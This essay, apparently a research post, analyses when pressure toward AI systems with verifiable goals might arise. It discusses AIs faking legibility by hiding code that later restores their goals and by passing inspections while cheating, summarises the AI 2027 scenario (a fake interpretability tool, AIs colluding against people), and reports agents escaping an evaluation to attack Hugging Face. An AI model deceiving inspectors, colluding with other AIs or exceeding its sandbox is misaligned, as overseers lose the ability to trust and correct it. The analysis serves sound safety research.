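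This process, called unravelling, depends on others knowing that the silent agent could have disclosed its information. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) compares it to a spell that forces whoever casts it to tell the truth. If everyone knows you could cast the spell before a first date or a criminal trial and you don't, people will trust you less than if the spell did not exist. At present no developer can prove what a frontier model's goals are, so customers learn nothing from the lack of a proof. Once a few developers can, and others know that it is affordable, systems without proofs will start to look worse, although they have not changed. This is another way the pressure could start late and then build quickly.

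The process can stop halfway if each of the four AIs loses something by proving its figure. Suppose the loss is equivalent to 15 percentage points. The 90% AI still gains by proving its figure, since staying silent would give it only the average of 60%. The average for the remaining silent AIs then falls to 50%, so the 70% AI gains by proving its figure too. That lowers the average to 40%, and the 50% AI would lose 15 points to gain 10. It stays silent along with the least reliable AI, and their partners can't tell the two apart.

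Some agents may be unable to disclose their goals. Clifton suggests that what a complex AI civilisation is willing to fight over might depend on so many factors that others could find out only by running resource-intensive simulations. A neural network whose developers can't read its goals has a simpler version of this problem, because it can't disclose anything that would establish what those goals are. Clifton also expects AIs to face further obstacles to disclosure early in their development, which are relevant to whether the pressure toward legibility comes late.

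Other agents can disclose but would suffer for it, because an opponent could exploit what it learned. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raid the surrounding fields if it is unsure. If the AI can't lie, it will always announce a strong castle, so its silence reveals a weak one. If the AI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, the honest AI loses 5 on average, while an AI that everyone knows can lie loses only 2. An AI that expected to be in this position would prefer to remain opaque.

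Bargaining creates a similar risk. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) models cases in which one side doesn't want the other to know everything about it, because the other side would then offer only the minimum that the first would accept. An AI with fully readable goals would reveal exactly how little it would settle for. Better engineering would not remove this disadvantage of legibility, which is probably greatest for the agents with the most to bargain over.

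Conditional disclosure could solve much of this. An agent would reveal its secrets only if the other side committed to an agreement about how to use them. In Clifton's example, one side's military strength determines its chance of winning a war, and it also has secret military technology. It reveals its strength and the technology on condition that the other side doesn't use its knowledge of the technology to do harm. The two sides then hold a lottery with the same odds as the war instead of fighting. Clifton says his 2022 paper with Anthony DiGiovanni shows that agents able to disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning there is no other outcome that both would prefer. They might still fail to coordinate on it.

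AIs could do this in a way that people can't. Clifton suggests that they make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have the copies send back only the information needed to reach a bargain, so that the originals never see each other's secrets. But each AI would need to know that the copy it inspected was accurate and that neither copy could send back anything else. They would also have to trust each other's commitments, which is the problem that legible goals were supposed to solve. Conditional disclosure therefore lets AIs do more with a limited ability to verify, but it can't replace that ability.

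### The incentive to seem legible

Miller and his co-authors argue that an AI might change its goals in order to have something reassuring to reveal. For example, an AI might promise Alice a reward for helping it. Once she has helped, it gains nothing by giving her the reward, and she knows this in advance, so she doesn't help. The AI would do better, even by its present goals, if it changed them so that breaking the promise would be very bad for it. This works only if the AI cares how others treat it and Alice can see at least part of its goals. Miller and his co-authors therefore expect many kinds of AI to want observable goals, and perhaps to converge on goals that others can easily verify in their code.

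If an AI can rewrite its own goals, its reputation would be a weaker substitute for inspection than a person's is. After cheating someone, the AI could change its goals and ask for a fresh start. It would therefore lose less by cheating, and others would have less reason to rely on its record. Partners will need to inspect AIs more as it becomes easier for AIs to modify themselves.

In the story that opens the paper, an AI makes its goals easier for people to understand because its programmers might otherwise turn it off. People can exert this pressure only while they can turn systems off. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would have no such reason to change its goals, and according to Miller and his co-authors, it would probably keep them. Observable goals would become useful to it again only if it had to deal with other powerful agents or expected to meet some later.

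The goals an AI chose to display might not be pleasant. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one of them can profit by visibly adopting a goal that makes any share below $80 intolerable. If both do this, they get nothing. For a similar reason, Clifton warns that making commitments more credible could lead agents to make more threats and lose more in conflicts overall.

Sceptics about bargaining with AIs raise a more basic objection. An agent that would cooperate has an incentive to be legible, but any agent has a stronger incentive to seem legible and then do as it likes. Miller and his co-authors accept this, and say an AI would be better off convincing others that it had changed its goals than actually changing them. For example, it might really change its goals but hide a program near its code that later changes them back. Or it might agree with everyone to keep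 its goals within certain limits, then exceed those limits in a way that only one favoured neighbour can see. This is false legibility, where an agent appears to have readable, cooperative goals but really has different ones.

In the earlier calculation, false legibility is tempting because defecting against an honest agent yields 5, while cooperating yields 3. Suppose fakers give up the same 0.3 to look legible, always defect, and pass inspection by honest legible agents with probability q. A faker then gets 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from meeting an honest agent, before subtracting the 0.3, compared with 2.8 for another honest agent. While fakers are rare, they do better than honest agents if q is greater than 0.45, which is half the rate at which honest agents recognise each other. Above this level, fakers drive out the honest agents. Opaque agents then take over again, because the fakers have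 nobody left to exploit and still give up 0.3 to look legible.

Inspection has to be better than this if fakers are already common, because an honest agent that accepts a faker gets 0. When fakers pass 40% of the time, honest agents do better than fakers only if they outnumber them by more than two to one. When fakers pass only 10% of the time, honest agents do better until fakers outnumber them by 14 to 1. Good inspection is therefore more useful if it arrives before false legibility spreads.

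So the objection does not rule out pressure toward legible designs. Everyone may prefer to fake, but the pressure depends on how often faking works. That is hard to measure, because an agent that is faking is trying to pass the inspection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whatever action it prefers, then equilibria in definite programs can support only the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. An inspection may therefore reveal a great deal about a system and still be useless if it misses the part that decides whether the system will cheat.

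Behavioural tests easily fail to deter cheating, because an agent that can distinguish them from the real interaction can behave well in every test and do something else in all other situations. Inspecting the system's internals would avoid this problem, but the inspection would have to cover everything that could affect the decision, including any hidden mechanism that might restore the old goals later. A report that explains 95% of a system gives little assurance if a deceptive system could fit its plans into the remaining 5%.

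Repeated inspections would help if their errors were independent. Three checks that each passed 90% of honest agents and 45% of fakers would together pass 73% of the honest agents and only 9% of the fakers. But a trick that fools one inspector may well fool the others, particularly if all three use the same method. More checks also raise the cost of legibility. If it tripled to 0.9 per meeting, legible agents would have to make up 62% of the agents one meets before legibility was worthwhile, even with no fakers. Stricter inspection can therefore protect honest agents but also delay the point at which being one is worthwhile.

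Systems that only look legible may also come before systems that are. Once customers or other AIs reward systems for looking readable, developers have a reason to make them look that way, even if inspections are poor. But they have no such reason to make the systems' goals actually readable until inspections can tell the difference. Until then, the success of products with reassuring explanations would be weak evidence of pressure toward real legibility.

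How good inspections must be depends on how much a successful deception is worth. If a faker could gain 50 instead of 5, it would do better than an honest agent even if it passed only 3.7% of the time. Fairly crude inspections might be enough for ordinary trade between AIs, since each deal is small and a partner can stop trading after the first betrayal. Deceiving people into giving up control would gain an AI far more, and people could not reverse the decision afterward. Inspections could therefore be good enough for AIs to trade with each other while still being much too weak for people to rely on when deciding whether to hand over power.

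## The case that the pressure comes after human control ends

Inspections good enough to support large agreements between AIs do not exist yet. People who expect the pressure to come late think that only AIs far more capable than today's could carry out such inspections, and that humans will no longer control how AIs are designed by then. Wei Dai's argument that agents able to merge would eventually win out is compatible with this view but doesn't imply it, because the argument doesn't include a date.

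### Dai's selection argument

Dai had described merging in 2008. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he argued that AIs would probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by combining their utility functions. A reader objected that an advanced AI's goals might be encoded in a neural network in a form nobody could write down. Dai answered that the AIs could merge without writing them down, by isolating the parts of each network that encode its goals and building a system that maximizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Some AIs' goals might be too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate, but Dai saw no reason why other AIs, with separable goals and nearly the same intelligence, shouldn't exist and outcompete them by merging.

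The argument for pressure toward legible AI has four premises: agents with separable goals can merge, merging makes coordination easier, agents with separable goals can be nearly as capable as others, and easier coordination is then enough for them to outcompete other agents. Each premise could become true at a different level of AI capability, and the pressure takes effect only when all four are true.

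Current AIs cannot merge in this sense. Developers combine models by manipulating their weights directly, but the result is not a compromise two agents have agreed on. Nobody knows how to find the part of a frontier model that encodes its goals. Dai thought AIs would probably have to look inside each other's networks even to decide how much each side's goals should count. That would take either far better tools for interpreting neural networks or a new kind of AI, which human researchers or AIs might produce.

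How much agents save by merging depends on what they control. Dai gave the example of two countries, A and B, which both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. If they could enforce an agreement, they could roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting and save the money. If they couldn't, A would attack anyway after losing the roll. B's chance of being conquered would then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so it would have little reason to agree. If both sides instead handed their armies to a successor they had built together, neither could attack the other afterward. But an AI that controls no army, money or computers has nothing to hand over. Only AIs with substantial resources of their own could save this much by merging, and people may already have lost control of such AIs.

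Human control may prevent AIs from merging. Dai pointed out that an AI that people can shut down or modify seemingly could not merge with one that people cannot correct, or can correct only in some different way. He raised this as a problem for safety research, since a developer that keeps its AIs correctable might leave them unable to compete. The full benefits of merging may therefore become available only once human control ends. But two companies could let their AIs merge under joint human supervision, as companies do when they form joint ventures, and AIs could gain from smaller agreements that leave people's authority intact.

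Much also depends on what "nearly as capable" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opaque AIs lose 15% of their potential output to disputes, monitoring and missed deals, while legible AIs lose only 5%. An opaque AI then produces 85% of its potential. A legible AI with 8% less potential produces 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 87% of the opaque AI's potential, which is more than the opaque AI produces. With 12% less potential, it produces about 84% and falls behind. The break-even gap is about 10.5%. Dai's argument doesn't cover the engineering question of whether people can build a legible system within that gap, or only superhuman designers can.

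Even if legible AIs have a real advantage, they would take time to spread. If AIs become decisive within a year or so of taking over design work, as in the fastest forecasts, opaque systems could still be in place when human control ends. Cooperation also doesn't win automatically. One critic compared AIs to organisms, which evolve to take the benefits of cooperation without contributing when they can. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. Verifying agents' goals would be one such mechanism, but then competition wouldn't favour agents that can merge until verification works.

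So all four premises could become true in 2029, with a design from a human laboratory, or in 2060, with one from an AI that no human controls, and Dai's reasoning would be the same. But elsewhere he suggested that self-improving AIs would probably end up with explicit goals, since these are easier to protect from drift and manipulation. That would place the change after AIs begin to redesign themselves, but not necessarily after they become decisive. He also thought that AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, could more easily make their goals explicit and merge. If so, the pressure might favour simple goals over ones that include most of what people care about.

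### Who could read a neural network

Joey Marcellino raised the main doubt about early verification in a short LessWrong post. People have written a great deal about superintelligences that cooperate by proving things about each other's source code. Marcellino questioned whether such proofs would be computationally feasible, since that code will probably be a neural network. The one reply was a guess that superintelligences deep into an intelligence explosion, when AIs rapidly improve AI, will no longer be neural networks.

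The exchange is only a few sentences long and the reply gives no reasons, but together the doubt and the reply make a case that the pressure comes after human control ends. Nobody can verify AIs' goals while AIs are neural networks, and by the time AIs have replaced neural networks with something easier to analyse, people may no longer be in charge.

Superhuman AIs might also learn to read neural networks without replacing them. One sceptic on LessWrong compared AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate using each other's brain scans. An AI could instead run a copy of its counterpart in a closed environment and watch it, but the sceptic expected this to be hard for AIs for the same reasons it is for people. Someone replied that AIs of roughly human ability might well fail to coordinate, but that vastly superhuman ones would be better at containing copies and making themselves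 transparent.

However, greater intelligence helps the deceiver as well as the inspector. Dai expected superintelligences to be much better than people at cheating people. He saw no reason to think they would cheat each other more successfully than people cheat each other, because their counterparts would also be better at catching them. If deception and detection improve together, greater capability alone won't make goals verifiable. Someone would still have to find a design or method that favours the inspector, and it isn't obvious that only a superintelligence could find one.

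Marcellino's doubt is also about proof, and small, repeated deals require less than proof. The difficulty of proving things about neural networks is therefore a better reason to expect that mergers will come late than that all pressure toward legibility will.

### What AIs may be able to do first

Even if AIs can eventually make credible agreements, they might not make them in time. Clifton gives three reasons for this, two of which apply mainly when several AIs are improving quickly.

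One reason the pressure might come later is that becoming transparent takes time. An opaque AI may be able to build a more transparent successor, but a rival could gain a critical advantage in the meantime. Suppose two AIs are equally strong and each doubles its strength every three months. One of them then stops improving for three months to make itself transparent, and ends up half as strong as the other. If each side's chance of winning a conflict is proportional to its strength, the transparent AI's chance falls from 50% to 33%. If strength doubled only every two years, the same pause would leave it with a 48% chance. An AI in this position would put off transparency until progress slowed. People could lose control before then, while progress was still fast.

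The two AIs could pause together, but each would need to know that the other had paused. It would help more if the transparent design already existed, because an AI that inherited readable goals from its human developers would have no redesign to put off. This obstacle therefore depends partly on what people build beforehand.

Clifton's second reason is that AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design complete successors, examine a rival's internals or reflect on their own thinking well enough to foresee conflicts. In the meantime, they might be little better than people at making credible agreements. Events in 2026 have fit this order so far. OpenAI restricted its Astra model over signs of critical cyber capabilities, while Anthropic did not claim that Claude could build its own successor. But developers are working hard to automate AI research, so the ability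 to redesign AIs may follow soon.

The third reason is that a very complex AI civilisation may be unable to disclose the relevant facts in a way others can verify. This problem would presumably grow as AIs became more complex, so it is a poor reason to expect the pressure to come late. A modest AI built in the next few years might be easier to describe completely than anything that exists after people lose control.

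People could also lose control before AIs learn to cooperate well. Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires in the Americas during conflicts with other Spaniards. AIs could likewise overpower people while still distrusting one another, if doing so takes much less coordination than merging does. The comparison is loose, since the conquistadors also had local allies and epidemics helped them.

### Agreements that people cannot join

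Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, makes a stronger claim in "AGI Ruin" (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster. He argues that people cannot take part in agreements between superintelligences, for instance because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He thinks the natural outcome in a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences with different goals is that the superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

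On this view, agreements based on reading code would reward AIs for being legible to other superintelligences, and people would gain nothing from that legibility. The pressure would also come too late if people lose control at about the time superintelligence arrives. Someone replying in the discussion of the list conceded that relatively weak AIs, trained by current methods, might fail to cooperate with each other, but asked what anyone would do with those AIs to prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

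A comment on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* offers a comparison that doesn't depend on reading code. The leader of a developing country tries to play two rival industrial nations against each other, but they see through the scheme because they understand each other better than they understand the leader, or than the leader understands them. People who hope that competition between AIs will protect them could be in the same position.

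However, people can sometimes deal with parties they cannot read. *AI rights for human safety* uses economic exchange between people and AIs as its model, and this does not require anyone to inspect code. One of its authors accepts that there are no guarantees, since conditions could change until no trade benefits both people and AIs. People might also use an AI they trust to read other AIs' code, which would let them take part in agreements they couldn't check themselves. But they would first have to verify that AI's goals.

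Yudkowsky's entry is brief and doesn't explain how superintelligences would come to read each other's code. His claim that people couldn't do it is more plausible than the implied claim that superintelligences could. If superintelligences can't either, the agreements he describes would need some other basis, and AIs would have less reason to build legible designs.

### A story in which legibility comes late

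*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which most of these things happen. An American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings. In the one where OpenBrain keeps racing, events happen in the following order.

| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | OpenBrain adds latent reasoning to its model's chain of thought, which potentially lets the model pass itself over 1,000 times more information. |
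| September 2027 | Worried staff ask for a new system that is transparent, even if it is less capable than the current one, Agent-4. |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as readable but very long and arcane code. The result is Agent-5. |
| December 2027 | This is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. |
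| 2028 | Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI agree to support each other's interests against people. |
| 2029 | The two AIs design a successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them both. |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone. |

In *AI 2027*, pressure toward legibility appears early but is too weak to force a change. OpenBrain's leaders are interested in a transparent system, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 later rewrites its network as readable code because an AI that understands its own workings can be made smarter and faster, not to make itself easier to trust.

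The readable code doesn't help people either. Agent-4 has been giving them needlessly confusing explanations of its research to keep them from using its discoveries to correct its goals. Agent-5 then gives them a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which is accurate in every test but falsely reports that those thoughts are harmless. AI goals become more readable to AIs while the people in charge are misled into thinking they can read them too.

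According to an appendix, the agreement would require Agent-5 and its rival to design a successor whose goals both can accept, and then to check that each side really replaces its old AIs. They would not have to read each other's goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this design is impossible today but would be easy once someone has learned to align superintelligences, because a method for making an AI follow a specification could also make it follow a treaty.

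They expect the replacement to be harder to check, but think neither side would need to trust the other, because breaking the agreement would get harder as the replacement progressed. If one side broke it when the replacement was 30% complete, that side would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran treaty-abiding AIs, along with all of its opponent's infrastructure.

If this is right, late pressure might affect very few designs. The two parent AIs could remain opaque until they are replaced, and only their successor, Consensus-1, would need goals that others could check. Once Consensus-1 has replaced them, it has no rival and no longer needs to be legible.

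In a published response to the scenario, Gatlen doubts that the AIs could make this agreement. A few months' difference in development could make one AI far more intelligent than the other, and the weaker one could not tell whether the stronger one was deceiving it about the successor. Gatlen also argues that a model's values are fused with its whole architecture. Based on intuition, he gives a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy. This is a strong claim, because Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that Agent-5 thinks 200 times faster than people, which would give it about two centuries of thinking time in a calendar year.

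Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. If a fight had a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control, they could agree instead to delete one of themselves at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20% chance that its rival does. This would double each AI's chance of surviving without combining their values. But each would need to be sure that the loser had been deleted, and Gatlen accepts that this could make the lottery fail too.

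His point about values is weaker for a successor that follows a written treaty, because nobody would have to extract the parents' values to write one. His point about unequal intelligence applies to both kinds of successor, since an AI that helps design Consensus-1 but can't fully understand the result is in much the same position as the people at OpenBrain.

The other ending of *AI 2027* changes the order. OpenBrain's oversight committee votes to slow down, and the company builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can follow. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so it is far from "nearly as capable". OpenBrain can accept the slower pace partly because the American government arranges for it to buy most of its domestic rivals' computing power. By January 2028 a successor, Safer-2, is as capable as Agent-4 was in October and is still transparent,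 although the next version is less so.

Here people choose legibility while they are in charge and make up much of the loss within months. The AIs still agree on a Consensus-1 in July 2028, but the American AI reports the whole negotiation to the White House, which could presumably have refused. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario has a similar scene where the White House hears about the AIs' deal and decides it is the only way forward.

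None of these stories is evidence about the real order of events. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and say they are not particularly attached to this scenario. They wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control from the same starting point. The committee votes 6–4 to race in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so even writers who find it plausible that the pressure comes after human control ends could reverse much of that order by changing one close decision.

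### If AIs never coordinate much better

Dai's argument depends on the idea that AIs would be vastly better at coordination. The economist Robin Hanson found this implausible on its face and said he would stay sceptical until he heard good arguments for it. He pointed out that many things besides conflicting goals affect coordination, and that agents with perfectly matching goals can still coordinate badly.

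Dai asked what these other things were, since he thought most coordination costs come from differences in goals. He also argued more generally that AI designers, or evolution among AIs, will "sooner or later" be able to explore a much larger range of possible minds than biological evolution could. Some of those minds must be much better than people at coordinating, and competition will favour them. Dai conceded that designers might have to give up coordination for something else they valued, but he thought this less likely the more of the range they explored. His argument is about the long run, so it answers Hanson without making early pressure any more likely.

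The two also disagreed about what would keep the peace. Hanson's "Prefer Law To Values" had compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Dai read this as a case for helping today's institutions, such as laws, survive into the AI era, and replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. If Hanson is right, AIs may keep using contracts and courts, as companies do, and pressure toward legible goals may never constrain them.

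Some AIs may not need much of an agreement. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference. AIs that could coexist on such terms would gain less from a merger.

Other doubts about AI coordination have less clear implications. A program that can copy itself anywhere may be hard to find and punish when it breaks an agreement, and AIs may differ so much in their goals and ways of thinking that they can't predict one another. Both problems would make agreements between AIs harder, but they would also make reputation and the courts less useful, so checking a partner's goals directly would become more valuable.

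Hanson's objection is also aimed at the claim that AIs will be vastly better at coordinating, but the pressure requires only that legible AIs gain more from better coordination than they lose in capability. In the earlier example, legible AIs lost 5% of their output to coordination problems and opaque ones lost 15%, so legible designs could be up to about 10.5% less capable and still produce as much. If legible AIs lost 13% instead, that margin would shrink to about 2.3%. An advantage that small would create pressure only if legibility reduced capability very little, which would probably take better designers than any working today.

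## The case that the pressure comes while humans still choose designs

A commenter who summarised Dai's 2019 post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, gave a reason to expect a smoother path than Dai expected. The commenter starts by assuming that AI will not change long-term trends, then adjusts for the evidence. Most technologies have not disrupted centuries-long trends in how people settle conflicts, and cooperation has probably been growing worldwide for the last few centuries. AIs will gradually come to understand the benefits of cooperation better than people do, so cooperation should also become easier gradually.

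If so, the benefits of being legible should first appear in systems much weaker than the ones Dai had in mind, since an agent well short of superintelligence can lose a contract because nobody trusts it. The commenter did not draw this conclusion, which requires a further inference. In a reply to Dai, the commenter said that to cooperate, people usually need to know that their goals match, know that the other side is willing, and understand what they would gain. Greater intelligence helps most with the last of these. The first two depend on being able to inspect the other side, and inspection may improve much more slowly. Gradual progress is therefore a good reason to expect early demand for legible AI, but a weaker reason to expect that anyone could meet it. The effects could also be sudden, since legibility starts to benefit an agent only once enough other agents are legible.

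While people still choose the designs, demand for legible AI could come from developers that hand research to AIs, from AIs asked to design their successors, or from people whose agents deal with other people's agents. They would want different things, and not all of them would need to know an AI's goals.

### Developers that hand over research

A developer that lets AIs do its research has to trust the models those AIs build. Making the models legible would require research and might make them less capable, but it would let the developer safely check less of the AIs' work.

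Legibility could be worth a lot once human review becomes the bottleneck, as code review had at Anthropic by June 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opaque model completes 200 research tasks a day and a person has to review every one. If the reviewers can manage 60, the developer gets 60 usable results. A legible model completes 20% fewer tasks, or 160 a day, but reviewers can see what it was trying to do and need to check only half of them. The same 60 reviews then yield 120 usable results, twice as many as with the opaque model.

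However, the developer has easier ways to get past the bottleneck. It can have other AIs do most of the reviewing, as Anthropic does, restrict what its agents can access, or read their chains of thought. With these methods, the developer doesn't need to know a model's goals, as long as the model can't do much damage or would probably be caught if it tried.

Being able to verify an AI's goals is worth more to its developer when monitoring would miss the damage. The clearest case is training a successor, since a hidden goal might have no visible effect until the successor was in use. If there were a 1% chance of a flaw that would do $100 billion of harm, removing it would be worth $1 billion to society. But a developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would pay at most $100 million, and less if fixing the flaw caused a delay that let a rival get ahead. Legal liability could narrow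 that gap. Without it, developers may want legible successors, but not enough to change what they build.

### AIs asked to design their successors

An AI that builds a more capable AI runs much the same risk as the people who built it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) concludes from this that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to.

Suppose an AI trained to make paperclips gives its successor a copy of its own training objective. If the objective rewards each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two become rivals for metal, and the successor is stronger. The objective could instead reward both AIs for every paperclip either one makes, but training doesn't always produce an AI that values its training objective. The first AI may have come to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards. The successor may discover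 that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI doesn't value paperclips themselves and would regard the successor as a disaster.

Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless, which suggests it had learned to value the keys themselves.

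To avoid this, an AI would have to work out its own learned goals and then make sure its successor had them. At present, an AI can't read those goals any better than its developer can. The AI would want its successor's goals to be fully verifiable, because it couldn't correct a mistake once the successor was more powerful. Its developer would have to accept a delay, or a less capable successor if only a weaker design could be checked.

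The timing depends on the order in which AIs learn to recognise the danger of a powerful AI with the wrong goals, to improve AI, and to give an improved AI the goals they want. Salib expects them to learn these in that order because each is harder than the last. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human level, at least if the AIs have their way. People and AIs would then be working on alignment with similar abilities. This is the strongest argument for early pressure from AIs themselves, since they would want readable goals while people could still turn down their designs.

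No such plateau had appeared by autumn 2026, when Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. This suggests that developers can get a great deal of help building successors before the AIs' preferences make any difference. It doesn't refute Salib, who was writing about AIs that match an average person at every cognitive task and have some choice about whether to help.

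Many readers objected when Salib posted a shorter version online. Several pointed out that an AI could become much more capable without changing its goals, by using faster chips, running more copies of itself, or training narrow AIs as tools. One suggested deleting copies after each task, which would leave little time for their goals to drift. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought these were less likely to transform what an AI can do. If the readers are right, AIs could go well beyond human level before they needed a legible successor, and the pressure would come later.

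Others suggested that an AI could change itself in small steps and restore a backup if its goals shifted. Posting as petersalib, he replied that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals and would refuse to go back. The AI might predict the shift and stop just before it, but he doubted it could do this without having solved interpretability. So even changing in small steps may depend on being able to read an AI's goals.

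A more serious problem is that the AI may not be free to refuse. One reader compared the choice to having a child who might become powerful enough to kill its parent, and would take that risk if the alternative was losing everything the parent cared about. An AI whose developer plans to replace it is in a similar position. If a successor it designs has a 40% chance of sharing its goals, and one designed by somebody else has a 10% chance, the AI does better to build its own, even though it can't check the result. Commenters on a LessWrong question, *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively...*, argue that developers will have AIs improve AI once the AIs are able to, and that this has already started to some extent. They also expect that an AI could take over the world before it could build a stronger AI that perfectly shared its values. In that case, the pressure would come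 late even if Salib is right about what AIs want.

AIs might also build legible successors for reasons unrelated to trust. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, argues against Salib that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. It suggests that an AI might, for example, work out how to build a far more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. But one of Salib's readers doubted that comprehensible designs would be more capable. If general-purpose learning beats systems built from separate, understandable parts, an AI that wants to be smarter has no reason to give up general-purpose learning.

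An AI that learned to verify its successor could also use that ability to pass on goals that people had never detected. One reader thought this would be easier for AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, than for AIs with anything like human values. Another doubted that a goal with 1,000 requirements would be much harder to pass on than one with 100.

### Agents working for different owners

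Commerce is the most ordinary source of early pressure. People and companies already have AI agents act for them, and those agents will increasingly have to deal with each other. An agent's owner would pay for legibility, probably through the price of the model, and would get deals that a less trusted agent would miss.

Agents need to protect their owners and still cooperate when both sides would gain, so training them to be nice would not be enough. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, point out that an agent with access to someone's bank account shouldn't give money away without permission, and that a purchasing agent shouldn't split the difference if it could get a better price. They tested whether language models could both protect their owners' interests and cooperate by writing programs for other agents to read, the arrangement that program equilibrium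 relies on.

They first tested whether models could understand such programs. They gave 12 language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code had been replaced with a meaningless string. Some weaker models did badly unless prompted to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40% to 80% on the original code with that prompt. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict.

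Newer models would presumably do better, but the question was fairly easy. A strategy counted as cooperative if it cooperated for ten rounds with a player that never retaliates, even if it would have defected in the eleventh.

The games used only one model, Kimi-K2. Each agent wrote a program to play ten rounds, and the program could read the opponent's code as it ran. Afterwards the agents saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs, for ten cycles in all. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, and some to use deception where it helped. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which a player gains a point for picking up a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent picks up a coin of that colour.

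The main results are average scores, not cooperation rates. Every kind of agent generally scored best against the cooperative ones. Agents with other instructions exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which higher-scoring kinds became more common, the Coin Game always ended with agents that simply maximised their score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

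This is some evidence that cooperation can survive when agents read each other's programs, even among models that are now well behind the best. It doesn't show that reading the programs caused the cooperation, because the main comparisons are between agents with different instructions, not between agents with open and hidden code. Simple reciprocal strategies also often support cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without any access to code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first cycle and much less after that, when they relied more on what the other player had done. Once the programs had that record, reading code during the game seems to have become less useful. The agents still responded to each other, and only 9.9% of their later programs showed no link to the opponent's previous one.

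An opponent that can read an agent's program also may not know the agent's goal. Suppose a cooperative agent and a deceptive agent both submit tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Their programs could be identical, so an opponent that understood every line would still not know which agent planned to write something worse for the next cycle. The deceptive agents in the experiment also wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. To identify these programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had another language model examine each agent's code and its plain-language strategy, which the opponent never saw.

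For many deals, though, the owners need only a readable program. If two agents are negotiating the price of one shipment, each could commit to a program that pays on delivery. Neither would have to know the other's general goals, as long as it was sure that the program it read was the one that would run. Goals would matter more in a long partnership, but even there contracts and reputation may be enough. Commerce could therefore create pressure for readable commitments quite early without creating much pressure for legible goals. The commitments might even reduce the pressure for legible goals by making it safe to deal with opaque agents.

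### Cooperation without any check

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in an evaluation of cyber skills worked together, against OpenAI's intentions, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They are not known to have checked each other's goals. The following month, the evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

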